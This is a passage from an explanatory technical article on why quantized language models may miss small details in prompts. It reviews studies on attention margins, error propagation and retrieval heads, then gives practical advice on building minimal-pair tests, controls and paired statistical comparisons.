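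Real models tolerate quantization error better than this example suggests. Distractors vary in score, and most of them in a long prompt may score far below the highest. Several heads can attend to the same token, and 29 percent of one head's attention may be enough for a correct answer.

### The same network, two tasks

The best support for the general argument comes from search. In *The Undetected Damage of Quantization on Retrieval and How to Fix It*, Zhou, Zirilli and colleagues (2026) used the same kinds of network as classifiers, which chose one label from a fixed list, and as retrievers, which ranked a collection of documents or images by similarity to a query. They quantized the weights to 4 bits with plain rounding, did not quantize the activations, and counted how often the first choice changed.

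| Network | Classification | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 (images) | 6.2% | 45.5% |
| ViT-L/16 (images) | 2.9% | 42.1% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B (text) | 4.3% | 33.4% |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, one identical copy for both jobs | 8.6% | 41.2% |

Rounding error was about the same size in classification and retrieval, but the top score's lead over the second was much larger in classification. The median lead was 5.73 times the 2ε threshold for classification inputs and only 0.08 times the threshold for retrieval queries. Developers train a classifier by comparing the right label with every other label, which pushes all the wrong labels well below it. They train a retriever by comparing the right document with only a sample of wrong ones, so training does not push the best match away from the second best.

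Across 2,118 combinations of model, task and quantization method, the ratio of lead to threshold had a rank correlation of −0.88 with the share of first choices that changed. The correlation was −0.58 for the lead alone and 0.05 for the size of the error alone. GPTQ, AWQ and three other methods that are more careful than plain rounding all reduced the number of changes, but the lead in retrieval stayed well below the threshold with every method.

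One result does not match the attention example. Making the text collections up to 58 times larger changed the share of searches whose first result changed by no more than three points, although the share rose sharply in image collections. A ranking changes only if a rival scores close to the leader, so thousands of irrelevant documents do no harm. In softmax, irrelevant tokens also receive some attention, and enough of them can dilute the attention on the right token. If a model's use of details is more like ranking than softmax, one similar line nearby should do more harm than pages of unrelated text.

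The figures of 33 to 46 percent do not apply to prompts. The study tested vision models and embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers for search. None of these networks had to write an answer that depended on one detail. The closest test used a reranker, which reads a query and a document together and scores the match. The document it ranked first changed for 5 to 10 percent of queries at 4 bits and 12 to 27 percent at 3 bits.

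Many changed results also did little harm. When a relevant document lost first place, another relevant one replaced it about a third of the time. In a test that passed the retrieved text to a full-precision Qwen3 8B, rounding the retriever to 4 bits changed 24 to 32 percent of the answers but shifted the share of correct answers by at most 1.6 percentage points.

### Which matrices matter

The query and key matrices produce the attention scores, so the margin argument would be stronger if rounding harmed those matrices most. Rababah and colleagues compared the distribution of values in each attention matrix before and after K-quant rounding and found that the query and key matrices changed most. In the Q3_K files, the KL divergence between the two distributions exceeded 5 for these two matrices and was near zero for the value and output matrices.

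These statistics describe the weights and are hard to interpret. At Q2_K the divergence was about 0.75 for all four matrices, so by this measure the query and key matrices were less distorted at 2 bits than at 3. K-quant files also mix formats, and Rababah and colleagues do not report how many bits each kind of matrix received. The value and output matrices may have been less distorted simply because they had more bits.

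A behavioral test suggests the opposite. In *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave four models short factual prompts such as "The capital of X is". Llama 3.1 8B recalled 7,777 facts at full precision and lost 2,116 of them, or 27 percent, after 4-bit GPTQ rounding. The other three models lost about 12 percent. The researchers then retested the lost facts with only one kind of matrix rounded at a time. The table lists the percentage of those facts each model still recalled.

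| Matrices rounded to 4 bits | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query and key | 89.7 | 89.9 | 71.0 | 76.1 |
| Value | 54.4 | 65.7 | 69.0 | 61.1 |
| Output | 88.6 | 89.7 | 78.9 | 81.8 |
| Feed-forward gate and up | 70.7 | 86.6 | 63.6 | 50.7 |
| Feed-forward down | 49.6 | 45.8 | 64.2 | 70.0 |

In Llama and Mistral, rounding the query and key matrices did little harm, while rounding the value or down matrices made the models lose a third to a half of these facts. Those two models could still attend to the right token, but the information they took from it was less accurate. In Qwen3 and Gemma, the damage was spread more evenly.

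The test is weak evidence about details in long prompts. "The capital of France is" contains almost nothing that competes with "France" for attention, so errors in the queries and keys are unlikely to matter. The same experiment on a page of near-identical lines could turn out differently, but nobody appears to have run it.

### Degradation and collapse

The same experiments suggest that 4-bit and 2-bit models fail in different ways. At 4 bits, the right answer usually slipped down the list of likely tokens but stayed in the top five or so, and attention was almost as concentrated as in the original model. When the researchers copied the original model's activations for the subject of the sentence into an early layer of the 4-bit model, it largely recovered the right answer, so the later layers still worked. They call this kind of failure signal degradation.

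At 2 bits, the right answer fell to a rank in the thousands, and the model produced common words such as "the". Attention was spread thinly over many tokens in every layer and had shifted to different tokens. In the feed-forward parts, more than 30 percent of the numbers that switch neurons on or off had changed sign. Copying in the original activations did not help. When only the first two layers of Llama 3.1 8B were rounded to 2 bits and the other 30 stayed at full precision, accuracy fell to 42 percent on facts the model had kept at 4 bits. The researchers call this computation collapse.

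The hypothesis that small details are lost first requires faint signals to fail before strong ones, which could happen during signal degradation. After a collapse, almost nothing works, so no order of loss can be observed. The hypothesis therefore applies only to quantized models that still function.

These 2-bit models differ from files labeled "2-bit", many of which average about 3 bits and still work. Diffuse attention may explain why the worst files fail at everything, but it doesn't explain well why a usable 3-bit file misses one line in a log.

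### Signal and noise

Zhou and colleagues, in the study that measured retention for 76 quantized versions, also looked for the internal cause of the losses. They compared the activations of the original and quantized models using a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels:

SNR = 10 × log₁₀(signal energy / error energy)

The signal is the original model's activations, the error is the difference that rounding makes, and energy is the sum of squares. At 20 decibels, the error has 1 percent of the signal's energy, and at 10 decibels it has 10 percent. In pairs of versions that differed only in bit width, the version with the higher ratio also kept more of its benchmark accuracy 98 percent of the time. The figure was 87 to 89 percent for pairs that differed only in quantization method.

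For the error that a single matrix introduces, the ratio splits into three terms:

SNR = M + S − N

M is the size of the weights relative to their rounding errors, S is how strongly the activations excite the original weights, and N is how strongly they excite the errors. Only M is the same for every prompt, so the same quantized model can be accurate on one kind of text and inaccurate on another. At 3 bits, the ratio was lower on the mathematics problems of GSM8K than on Wikipedia text or common-sense questions, mainly because the activations lined up more closely with the rounding errors.

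If a small detail produces a weak signal, it would have a low S, and ordinary errors could obscure it. This is an inference, because the study did not measure prompts whose answers depend on one detail. Its ratios also sum energy over all the tokens in a text, so a detail carried by one or two tokens would barely affect them.

Errors also grow or shrink on the way through the model. If R is the error entering a block as a fraction of the signal, the error leaving it is approximately

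R(next) = G × R + Q

where Q is the new error from that block and G is the factor by which the block amplifies or dampens the old one. Suppose Q is 0.01 in each of 30 blocks. If G is 1.1, the error at the end is 1.6 times as strong as the signal, and if G is 0.95, it is only 0.16 times as strong. In Qwen3 models rounded to 3 bits, the small ones amplified errors through much of the middle of the network, while the larger ones mostly passed errors on unchanged or slightly reduced. Larger models also introduced less new error, and the two effects together account for their better retention at 3 bits.

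### Inputs that break under every method

Some inputs fail however the rounding is done. The clearest figures come from Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, who mostly rounded activations to 4 bits rather than weights. They asked four models 2,000 trivia questions under several quantization settings. The sets of questions lost under two settings of the same model overlapped 1.1 to 2.6 times as much as they would have if the losses were independent. Which questions are lost therefore depends on the model and the question as well as on the rounding.

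The size of the residual stream may be one cause. The residual stream is a list of numbers for each token, to which every block adds its output. Before each attention and feed-forward part, a normalization step called RMSNorm divides this list by its typical size, so the same error matters more where the stream is small. An error of 0.5 is 5 percent of a list whose typical size is 10, and 25 percent of one whose typical size is 2. Chang and others (2025) also trace the failures of some inputs under low-bit quantization to an effect at the RMSNorm step. If prompt details tended to have small residual streams, this would be another reason for them to fail early, but that link is speculative.

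Rounding can also distort what the activations represent. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, patterns that often match a recognizable concept. Duan (2026), cited by Gupta's team in a study of attention heads discussed below, found that rounding Gemma 2 2B to 7 bits degraded 18.7 percent of its active features even though perplexity improved. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests, rounding activations at one point in the model tended to weaken features because small values became zero, while random noise of the same size tended to strengthen them. Faint features are the most likely to disappear this way. However, these tests rounded activations, and rounding weights does not directly delete small activations.

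### Heads that copy and retrieve

Two kinds of attention head matter most for using information from earlier in a prompt. When a token appears a second time, an induction head attends to the token that followed it the first time. For example, if "Dr. Okafor" appears early in a text, the head makes "Okafor" more likely after a second "Dr." When the model begins its answer, a retrieval head attends to the fact in the prompt that answers the question and makes the model more likely to copy it.

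Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested both abilities with random tokens, so that a model could not guess the answer from its knowledge of ordinary language. The induction test asks the model to continue a repeated sequence. The retrieval test lists 16 or 64 key-value pairs and asks for the value of one key. Although the study is mainly about activations, it includes these results for models in which only the weights were rounded, to 4 bits with GPTQ:

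| Model | Induction | Retrieval, 16 pairs | Retrieval, 64 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 97.1 → 96.7 | 49.5 → 47.2 | 19.3 → 14.8 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 97.8 → 97.7 | 44.2 → 49.3 | 11.6 → 14.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 97.8 → 97.7 | 51.0 → 46.4 | 20.0 → 16.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 98.3 → 98.0 | 38.0 → 35.9 | 11.9 → 10.0 |

Copying was almost unaffected. Retrieval accuracy fell in three of the four models, which lost 5 to 9 percent of their original accuracy with 16 pairs and 16 to 23 percent with 64. That fits the softmax example, in which the same error does more harm when there are more distractors. But the drops for Llama and Gemma with 16 pairs are small enough to be chance, and Qwen3 4B and Gemma lost slightly fewer percentage points with 64 pairs than with 16. Qwen3 1.7B improved on both tests, and the researchers don't know why. With AWQ, which also rounds only the weights, Qwen3 8B's retrieval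 accuracy dropped from 48.0 to 38.3 percent, while its perplexity rose only from 19.9 to 21.0.

To find out which heads fail, Sathyanarayanan and Xu rounded the activations of three models to 4 bits and then restored the original output of selected heads. Restoring one head at a time helped induction for 7, 10 or 11 of the 12 most influential heads, depending on the model, but helped retrieval for only 0, 1 or 2 of the 12. Restoring the top 30 heads together recovered 59 to 74 percent of the loss on the retrieval test. Under activation rounding, retrieval therefore fails through small errors spread across many heads.

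The researchers also tested the margin argument directly, again with rounded activations. In 64 heads of Qwen3 4B that attended to the right key, they measured for each prompt the key's lead over the strongest distractor and the noise that rounding added to the scores. If narrow leads explain missed retrievals, these measurements should predict which prompts fail. The researchers scored the predictions on a scale where 0 is no better than knowing the overall failure rate and values near 1 are almost perfect, and they decided in advance that a score below 0.2 would count as a failed prediction. The predictions scored 0.010 on retrieval and 0.033 on induction. A version with no fitted parameters predicted that 1 percent of prompts would fail in a setting where 37 percent did.

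A narrow margin was more useful for predicting which answers would change when it was measured in the final output scores than in individual attention heads, where it had almost no predictive value. The right token's lead in the output scores reached 0.147 for retrieval and 0.403 for induction. The test covered one model and did not involve rounded weights, so it does not rule out the softmax mechanism for low-bit files. The softmax example illustrates how a detail could be lost, but the evidence so far does not show that details are lost that way.

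### How other heads compensate

Head-level errors may predict so little partly because other heads make up for them. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues, 2026) studied sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the next word should be "Mary". Retrieval heads raise the score of "Mary", while copy-suppression heads lower the score of a name the model is already about to produce. When the retrieval heads weaken, the suppression weakens too, and some of the remaining heads add more support for the right name.

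Gupta and colleagues rounded the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits with a deliberately poor method. Those heads lost 1.70 points of direct support for the right name, but the name's final lead fell by only 0.54 points.

Compensation was weaker in larger models. With careful 4-bit rounding of the retrieval heads, 55 percent of the damage reached the output in the 410-million-weight model and 91 percent in the 12-billion-weight model, with some variation in between. When the researchers switched heads off entirely and compared the models at equal damage, the smallest recovered all of the loss and the largest only about a quarter. One reason is that the largest model had less suppression to release. Suppression was about 25 percent of the right name's lead in the smallest model and 5 percent in the largest.

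This can be consistent with the finding that larger models lose less when quantized, because the two results measure different things. Gupta and colleagues compared models after similar damage to their retrieval heads. Larger models may suffer less damage from the same rounding, as the signal-to-noise study found. Rounding up to 40 heads in one mid-sized Pythia model and 170 in another to 4 bits did not do enough damage to reach the researchers' target.

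The experiment also used only one type of sentence, left all weights outside the chosen heads at full precision and excluded the suppression heads from rounding. The right name started with a lead of about 4 points, so losing half a point would rarely change the answer. The results are still a reason not to assume, after testing a small model, that a large one will tolerate damaged heads equally well. In a real low-bit file, the compensating heads are rounded too, so the model may be less able to recover than these experiments suggest.

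### Other explanations for a missed detail

A quantized model can miss a detail for reasons unrelated to narrow margins. Each explanation predicts a different pattern of failures.

| Explanation | Predicted pattern |
|---|---|
| Narrow margins | Failures increase when similar material surrounds the detail, and the prompts that the original answered narrowly fail first |
| Habit overrides the prompt | The wrong answers are the familiar ones, and tests without a familiar answer show no loss |
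| General difficulty | Fine-detail tasks lose no more than other tasks on which the original scores equally low |
| Lost knowledge | Questions that rely on memory lose more than questions whose answer is in the prompt, and details that involve rare words fail first |
| A rounded KV cache | The loss appears even with full-precision weights, and disappears when the cache stays at 16 bits |
| Position errors or a cut-off prompt | The loss depends on where in the prompt the detail stands |

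Accuracy fell in most of the random-token tests, where there is no familiar answer to give, so a tendency to give familiar answers cannot fully explain failed retrieval. That tendency could still matter in ordinary text, where a model may complete a well-known phrase and ignore the one changed word. Comparing responses to altered riddles at several precisions could show whether it does, but nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

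Lost knowledge is the best-supported rival explanation. In Sathyanarayanan and Xu's tests with 4-bit activations, accuracy on trivia questions answered from memory fell by 10 to 23 percent at the best settings. On CoQA, where the answer is in a passage in the prompt, it fell by at most 6 percent. Llama 3.2 3B with both weights and activations at 4 bits lost about 24 percent of its accuracy on one trivia set and 4 percent on CoQA. If prompt details were lost first, accuracy should have fallen more on CoQA than on trivia. However, CoQA passages are short, and on documents of up to 8,000 tokens the loss was 8 to 15 percent, closer to the trivia figure.

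The facts that disappeared were mostly rare ones. Of the questions a model answered correctly at full precision, three of the four models lost 43 to 51 percent of those that no other model could answer, but only 6 to 9 percent of those that all the others could. Once the researchers accounted for this, a model's confidence in the right answer predicted little about which facts it would lose. This counts somewhat against explaining the losses by margin alone, although confidence in the right answer is not quite the same as the margin, which is the right answer's lead over the runner-up.

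Lost knowledge can also look like inattention. In rare-word tests by Singh and colleagues, the small Granite model had lost the meaning of "dirge" after rounding but could still put the word in a sentence. Similarly, a model that has lost the meaning of an unusual drug name or legal term may read a warning about it but fail to apply it, which would look to a user as if it had missed the warning.

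Small details may be lost first simply because they are hard for the model to handle, just as rounding reduces accuracy more on hard mathematics problems than on easy ones. This explanation is the most difficult to separate from the margin argument, because models often answer hard questions by a narrow margin. Showing that details are special would require evidence that rounding affects them more than other material that was equally difficult for the original model. Nobody appears to have made that comparison.

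Errors in the KV cache change the keys and values directly, so the softmax arithmetic applies to them as well. They can do great harm even when the weights are not rounded, as the needle tests with a 2.25-bit cache showed. Position faults and truncation produce a different pattern. A model that loses the start of its prompt will miss every detail there, however conspicuous, but still find small ones near the end. Rounding the weights could also make distant details harder to find than near ones, so a loss that depends on position does not by itself rule out weight rounding as the cause.

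## Building a test for attention to detail

Published work has not compared detail prompts with other prompts that are equally hard for the original model, but a single tester can run that comparison at modest cost. When Migdał tested Qwen3.8 27B, renting graphics cards cost $663 to run GPQA Diamond and IFBench, which use one-shot questions, on six files. Terminal-Bench cost $2,308 for three files. A test with yes-or-no answers would be closer to the cheaper benchmarks. It needs the same controls on engine, template and context length as any other comparison of precisions.

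### Write the prompts in minimal pairs

A minimal pair is two prompts that are identical except for one small change that reverses the answer. For example, a shop's 600-word returns policy might contain the sentence "The 30-day period includes clearance items" in one prompt, with "includes" changed to "excludes" in the other. The question in both prompts is whether a customer can return a clearance lamp bought ten days ago. Only the changed word can justify a different answer. The wording should be common, because a small quantized model may have lost the meaning of a rare term and would then fail for a reason other than inattention.

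Counting a pair as correct only when the model answers both prompts correctly removes the credit it would get for habitually favoring one answer. If the model overlooks the word that distinguishes the prompts, it says "yes" to each prompt with the same probability y. Its chance of getting both right is y × (1 − y), which is at most 25 percent, when y is one half, and zero if the model always gives the same answer. If the prompts were scored separately, the model would average 50 percent for any value of y. With four answer options, the chance of guessing both correctly falls to 1 in 16.

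### Add two controls

A model that fails the lamp question may not have found the sentence about clearance items, or may have found it and not applied it to the lamp. To tell these apart, the tester gives the model the same policy in a fresh conversation and asks directly whether the 30-day period includes clearance items. The tester uses a fresh conversation because the direct question would point the model to the sentence.

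| Direct question | Lamp question | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | The model can find the detail on request but did not use it |
| Wrong | Wrong | The model does not find the detail, or does not understand it |
| Wrong | Right | A lucky guess or a badly written prompt |

A right answer to the direct question shows that the model can still read the sentence. It does not prove that the model noticed the sentence when it answered the lamp question, because the direct question names the thing to look for.

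Open questions need a second control. Suppose the prompt is a log of 300 backups, one of which copied no files, and the question is whether anything in the log needs attention. A model that reports a problem in every log will catch every real one. The tester therefore also needs a clean copy of each log, and has to count false alarms separately. These invented figures show what can go wrong otherwise:

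| | Reports the odd line when present | Reports a problem when there is none | Both logs right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80% | 10% | 72% |
| Quantized | 85% | 35% | 55% |

On the logs with an odd line, the quantized model looks slightly better than the original, but on the clean logs it raises more than three times as many false alarms. The last column assumes the two answers in a pair are independent. The prompt should also require the model to quote the line it objects to, so that a complaint about the wrong line does not count as a catch.

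### Vary position, length and distractors

Mekala and colleagues found that 4-bit models did about as well as the originals on texts of 8,000 tokens but much worse at 128,000, so a test at a single length could miss a loss. A reasonable test would put the detail near the start, middle and end of prompts of about 1,000, 8,000 and 64,000 tokens.

The test should vary the number of distractors separately from prompt length, because length and similarity may harm performance in different ways. Unrelated text only makes the prompt longer, but the model can confuse the relevant sentence with others of the same form, such as "The 30-day period excludes opened software". With three positions, three lengths and three numbers of distractors, there are 27 combinations, so 400 pairs leave about 15 for each. That is too few to draw conclusions about a single combination, but the three lengths can be compared,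 with about 133 pairs each. Every version of the model has to answer the same prompts.

### Choose prompts that the original sometimes fails

A test can reveal a loss from quantization only if the original model does well enough for a drop to show. On NoCha, the original models scored barely above chance. *Granite 4.1 3B SVG Pelican Gallery* (Willison, 2026) had the same problem with Willison's usual informal test, which asks a model for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle. Across 21 files of one 3-billion-weight model, from 1.2 to 6.34 GB, picture quality showed no relation to file size because nearly all the pictures were bad.

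Prompts that the original model always gets right are not much more useful, because rounding is unlikely to change an answer that wins by a wide margin. In document-search tests by Zhou and colleagues, 4-bit rounding changed the first result for 53 percent of queries where the original model's lead was less than 0.05 times the size that is safe from rounding error, but for only 1.9 percent where the lead was 0.2 to 0.5 times that size.

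To find suitable prompts, the tester can run the original model ten times on each candidate pair, with random sampling on, and keep the pairs it passes between two and eight times. The tester should then discard those runs and measure the original's score again, because some pairs get through the screening by luck. If the lucky runs also served as the baseline, the quantized model would seem to have lost ability that the original never had. The tester should not use the quantized model's results to select pairs. Because everyday prompts are mostly easier than these, the test will exaggerate the loss a user would notice. It is meant for comparing kinds of prompt and levels of precision.

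### Test several files and run each one twice

Testing the same model at several bit-widths is worth the extra work, because a loss caused by quantization should grow as the number of bits falls, while a chance difference usually will not. For a current 27-billion-weight model, the files might average 16, 8.5, 5, 4 and 3 bits per weight.

One file cannot stand for its whole bit-width. On 120 competition mathematics problems, Migdał, in *Do Qwen3.6 27B quantizations break the pelican?*, measured 73.3 percent for a Q3_K_M file and 54.2 percent for a Q3_K_S file of the same model. A different sample of calibration text can also change which method looks better. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, made 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ versions from identical calibration samples and repeated this with five different samples. In five of eight combinations of model and benchmark, the choice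 of sample decided which method came out ahead. (This author is not the Singh of the rare-word study.)

The same file can also disagree with itself. Blagojevich and Sunderland (2026), in *The Noise Floor of a Quantization Comparison*, tested Cloudflare's two Clef models, which pick one option from a fixed list, much as a yes-or-no test requires. They counted how many of 2,400 answers changed:

| Comparison | 9 billion weights | 27 billion weights |
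|---|---|---|
| BF16 in llama.cpp, before and after a restart | 0 | 0 |
| BF16 in vLLM, before and after a restart | 0 | 4 |
| 4-bit NVFP4 in vLLM, before and after a restart | 20 | 22 |
| BF16 against Q8_0, both in llama.cpp | 21 | 25 |
| BF16 against Q4_K_M, both in llama.cpp | 139 | 84 |
| BF16 against NVFP4, both in vLLM | 139 | 136 |

Restarting the 4-bit file in vLLM with identical settings changed about as many answers as rounding to 8 bits did in llama.cpp. The original model's noise floor in vLLM would have been a poor estimate of the quantized file's, so the tester has to measure each file's noise floor with its own repeat runs. All the changes from rounding to 4 bits were still well above every noise floor in the study.

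Random sampling adds much more disagreement between runs of the same file. If a model passes a prompt with probability p, two runs disagree on that prompt with probability 2p(1 − p). That is 18 percent when p is 0.9 and 50 percent when p is 0.5, and the screening above deliberately favors prompts with p near 0.5. The tester can turn sampling off for the main comparison or take several samples per prompt.

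### What the pelicans show about single runs

Migdał's first test of Qwen3.6 27B collected one drawing of a pelican from each of 25 files, ranging from 54.7 GB down to 9.6 GB. The drawings differed, but seemingly by chance. A harder request, for an animated train of gears, was more misleading. The 8-bit file reached its 32,000-token limit without producing a picture, while a 2-bit file finished in 3,700 tokens. Someone who saw only those two runs would have concluded that the 8-bit file was the damaged one.

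In July 2026 Migdał called one pelican per model "a seed lottery" and repeated the test with five drawings per file. Gemini 3.6 Flash compared the drawings two at a time without being told which file had drawn which. Migdał turned the wins into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, in which a file that leads another by Δ points wins a comparison with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ)), so a 1-point lead means winning about 73 percent of the time. Only the 2-bit files clearly lost. The smallest of them scored about 3 points below the rest and lost roughly 19 comparisons in 20. The single drawings had not shown these differences.

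Repeated runs on the same questions measure only the chance in the model's answers. *VANTAGE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for models that interpret images, reports three runs of one model with different random seeds. The standard deviation was below half a point on all five tasks, but the paper does not treat that as an error bar for comparing models, because a different set of questions could shift the scores much more. *DecoyCount* (2026), which tests counting in images, uses repeats more narrowly, to set a threshold for comparing two single runs. Three runs per condition gave a standard deviation σ of 0.70 points, and two single runs count as different only if they are more than 1.96 × σ × √2, or about 1.9 points, apart.

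The tester should combine repeated answers to a prompt into one pass rate before comparing versions, rather than count each answer as a separate prompt. Singh and colleagues did this with the three runs per word in their inclusion task. For a fixed number of generated answers, new prompts are at least as informative as repeats, though they take longer to write.

### A worked comparison

Suppose a full-precision model and its quantized version each answer 400 test prompts once, with sampling turned off. A pair of prompts scored together counts as one prompt. The full-precision model gets 300 right and the quantized model gets 288.

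| | Quantized right | Quantized wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Original right | 270 | 30 |
| Original wrong | 18 | 82 |

The quantized model failed 30 prompts that the original model passed and passed 18 that the original failed, so the flip rate is 48 / 400, or 12 percent, and accuracy fell by 3 points. McNemar's exact test ignores the 352 prompts on which the two versions agree. It assumes that rounding is as likely to help as to harm, so that each of the 48 flips is like a fair coin toss, and gives the probability of a split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 under that assumption.

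In a smaller example, from *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026), a new method fixes eight problems that the old method got wrong and breaks one that the old method got right. Nine coin tosses have 512 possible outcomes, 10 of which have at most one head. Doubling 10/512, because the imbalance could have gone either way, gives a p-value of 0.039. For the 48 flips, the spreadsheet formula 2*BINOM.DIST(18,48,0.5,TRUE) does the same calculation and gives about 0.11.

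A split at least as uneven as 30 to 18 would turn up about one time in nine even if rounding did no harm on balance, too often to meet the usual threshold of 0.05. Had the 48 flips split 32 to 16, the p-value would have been about 0.03. The common shortcut, which uses a bell curve without a correction, gives 0.08 for the 30 to 18 split. In close cases, the choice between the exact test and the shortcut can decide whether a result is significant. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) describes two models whose gap on a common-sense benchmark is significant by the shortcut (0.049) but not by the exact test (0.054).

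The result also does not show that the quantized model is as good as the original, because a 95 percent interval for the true change runs from a gain of about 0.4 points to a loss of 6.4. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which also compares results on 400 paired items, recommends reading a non-significant difference as "no evidence of effect at n=400" rather than "no effect".

### How many prompts would settle it

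Kotawala's formula for the required number of prompts, rewritten in terms of the flip rate f and the drop in accuracy d, is

N = 7.85 × (f − d²) / d²

The constant gives an 80 percent chance of detecting a real drop at the 0.05 threshold. With f = 0.12 and d = 0.03, N is about 1,040, more than two and a half times the 400 prompts in the example. With 400 prompts and this flip rate, a tester can reliably detect only drops of about 4.8 points or more. Because the observed drop is uncertain, it is better to set d before the test, based on what size of drop would matter.

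Showing that a file is good enough takes a different test. The certification study by Singh recommends stating a margin in advance, such as 2 points, and claiming equivalence only if the 90 percent interval for the difference lies entirely inside it. These are the numbers of prompts that the two tests need at a 12 percent flip rate:

| Size of the difference | To detect a drop this large | To show the difference is smaller than this |
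|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 9,400 | 7,420 |
| 2 points | 2,350 | 1,855 |
| 3 points | 1,040 | 825 |

The last column is for a true difference of zero, and any real difference would raise its values. The example's flip rate of 12 percent matches the median across the 1,707 published comparisons that Singh collected. Singh also examined 16 published claims that a compressed model matched its original, and none had stated a margin in advance.

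Both calculations treat prompts as independent, but prompts made from the same template are not. If 400 prompts come from 20 templates and results within a template have a correlation of 0.1, the variance is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as large, and the 400 prompts give about as much information as 138 independent ones. This correlation can make a ranking unreliable. In the top ten of the MMLU-Pro leaderboard, Kotawala found that 4 of 9 gaps between neighbors were too small for the benchmark to resolve, and 6 of 9 after allowing for questions that share a subject. It is better to write many templates with a few prompts each.

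### Do details suffer more than other abilities?

Heavy rounding lowers most scores, so even a clear loss on detail prompts would not show that attention to detail declines first. The tester also needs ordinary prompts that match the detail prompts in length and answer format, and on which the original model does equally well, but whose answers do not depend on one easily missed element. For example, a question could require calculating a refund from several rules stated prominently in the policy. The tester then subtracts the loss on the ordinary prompts from the loss on the detail prompts, a difference that statisticians call an interaction.

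Suppose the original also gets 300 of 400 ordinary prompts right, and the quantized model loses 24 of them and gains 20. That is a drop of 1 point, so the detail prompts lost 2 points more. Each drop has its own sampling error, and the two combine:

standard error = √((0.1191 + 0.1099) / 400) = 0.024

Here 0.1191 and 0.1099 are the values of f − d² for the two sets. The 95 percent interval for the extra loss on details runs from −2.7 to 6.7 points, so the result is compatible with a smaller loss on details than on ordinary prompts. Reliably detecting a real extra loss of 2 points would take about 4,500 prompts of each kind. If separate tests find a significant loss on details but not on ordinary prompts, that does not show that the loss on details is larger, because p-values of 0.04 and 0.10 can come from nearly equal losses.

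The detail prompts and the ordinary prompts need equal accuracy before quantization, because otherwise the choice of scale can determine which set appears to lose more. Suppose quantization lowers accuracy from 75 to 72 percent on the detail prompts and from 95 to 92 percent on the ordinary ones. Both sets lose 3 points, but the odds of a correct answer (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) fall 14 percent on the detail prompts, from 3 to 2.6, and 39 percent on the ordinary ones, from 19 to 11.5.

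Singh and colleagues faced this difficulty because even small models nearly always included a supplied word but were less reliable at defining it. They fitted a logistic regression with a term for the interaction between rounding and task. For the 1-billion-weight Granite model, rounding changed the odds of a correct definition by a factor that was 0.21 times the factor for including the word. They treated this only as supporting evidence, because such a gap can shrink on another scale. Their main evidence was a comparison of rare and common words within the definition task. If both sets start at 75 percent correct, the same set shows the larger loss whether the loss is measured in percentage points or in odds.

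Two sets of prompts on which the original model is equally accurate can still differ in margin, the gap between the probabilities it gives to "yes" and "no". The tester can measure this gap and repeat the comparison on prompts with similar margins. If detail prompts lose more accuracy after quantization when the sets are matched on accuracy, but not when they are matched on margin, narrow margins explain the extra loss. If detail prompts still lose more at equal margins, something else about them makes them more sensitive to quantization.

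### Judges and multiple comparisons

A program can check yes-or-no answers, but its rules need checking too. In Singh's certification study, changing the rule for extracting the final answer raised one model's score on school mathematics from 23.2 to 56.6 percent, though the model's output was the same. The test should also count empty answers separately, because they can result from a different failure than missing a detail. Migdał's 1-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B often reasoned until they reached the token limit and returned nothing.

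Free-text answers are harder to score because scoring errors can vary with precision. The rare-word study scored definitions against synonym lists, which led it to reject some correct definitions because of their wording. For models with fewer than 2 billion weights, a language-model judge found that 63.7 percent of the rejected definitions were correct at full precision, but only 25.6 percent at Q2_K. The researchers hid the model and precision from the judge, shuffled the definitions, and chose a judge whose developer had made none of the tested models. A human reviewer who could not see the automatic scores agreed with the judge on 62 of 65 definitions. If a judge compares two answers side by side, the tester should show each pair in both orders, since language models can favor whichever answer comes first.

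Testing four quantized files at three prompt lengths makes 12 comparisons. If rounding changed nothing and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 percent. To correct for this with Holm's method, the tester sorts the p-values, compares the smallest with 0.05/12, the next with 0.05/11 and so on, and stops at the first that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini–Hochberg method is a less strict option for hundreds of comparisons and limits the expected share of false findings. In the rare-word study, it reduced the number of significant results among 436 comparisons from 127 to 95.

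It also helps to write down the main comparison before seeing any results. Blagojevich and Sunderland recorded five predictions in advance, and two failed, including the prediction that 8-bit FP8 rounding would change no more answers than restarting the server. For a test of attention to detail, the natural choice is the extra loss on detail prompts at one precision chosen in advance. Patterns by position, length or number of distractors can suggest what to test next on fresh prompts.

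## Choosing a precision and repairing the damage

When a low-bit model fails a test, it makes sense to try remedies in order of effort, from those that take a few minutes or one download to those that involve training.

### Check the set-up, then try another file

A quick way to check the set-up is to run the failing prompts on an 8-bit file of the same model, with the same engine, template and context length. Rounding to 8 bits rarely does harm, so if that file fails too, the fault is probably in the set-up or the model itself. An 8-bit file that is too large for the graphics card can run partly from main memory, which is slow but good enough for a few dozen prompts.

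Set-up errors can lower benchmark scores as much as heavy rounding does. Unsloth reports that fixing an error in how vLLM normalized the queries and keys of Llama 4 raised the model's MMLU-Pro score from 68.58 to 71.53 percent. The drop from the 4-bit to the 2-bit version of Unsloth's own Gemma 3 27B files was about the same size, 2.8 points on the easier MMLU.

The next step is a different file of the same size. *LookAtMyQuant* (2026) describes a program that builds quantized files, and compares its output with published files of Gemma 4 E2B, a small Google model:

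| File | Size | KL divergence | GSM8K, 250 problems |
|---|---|---|---|
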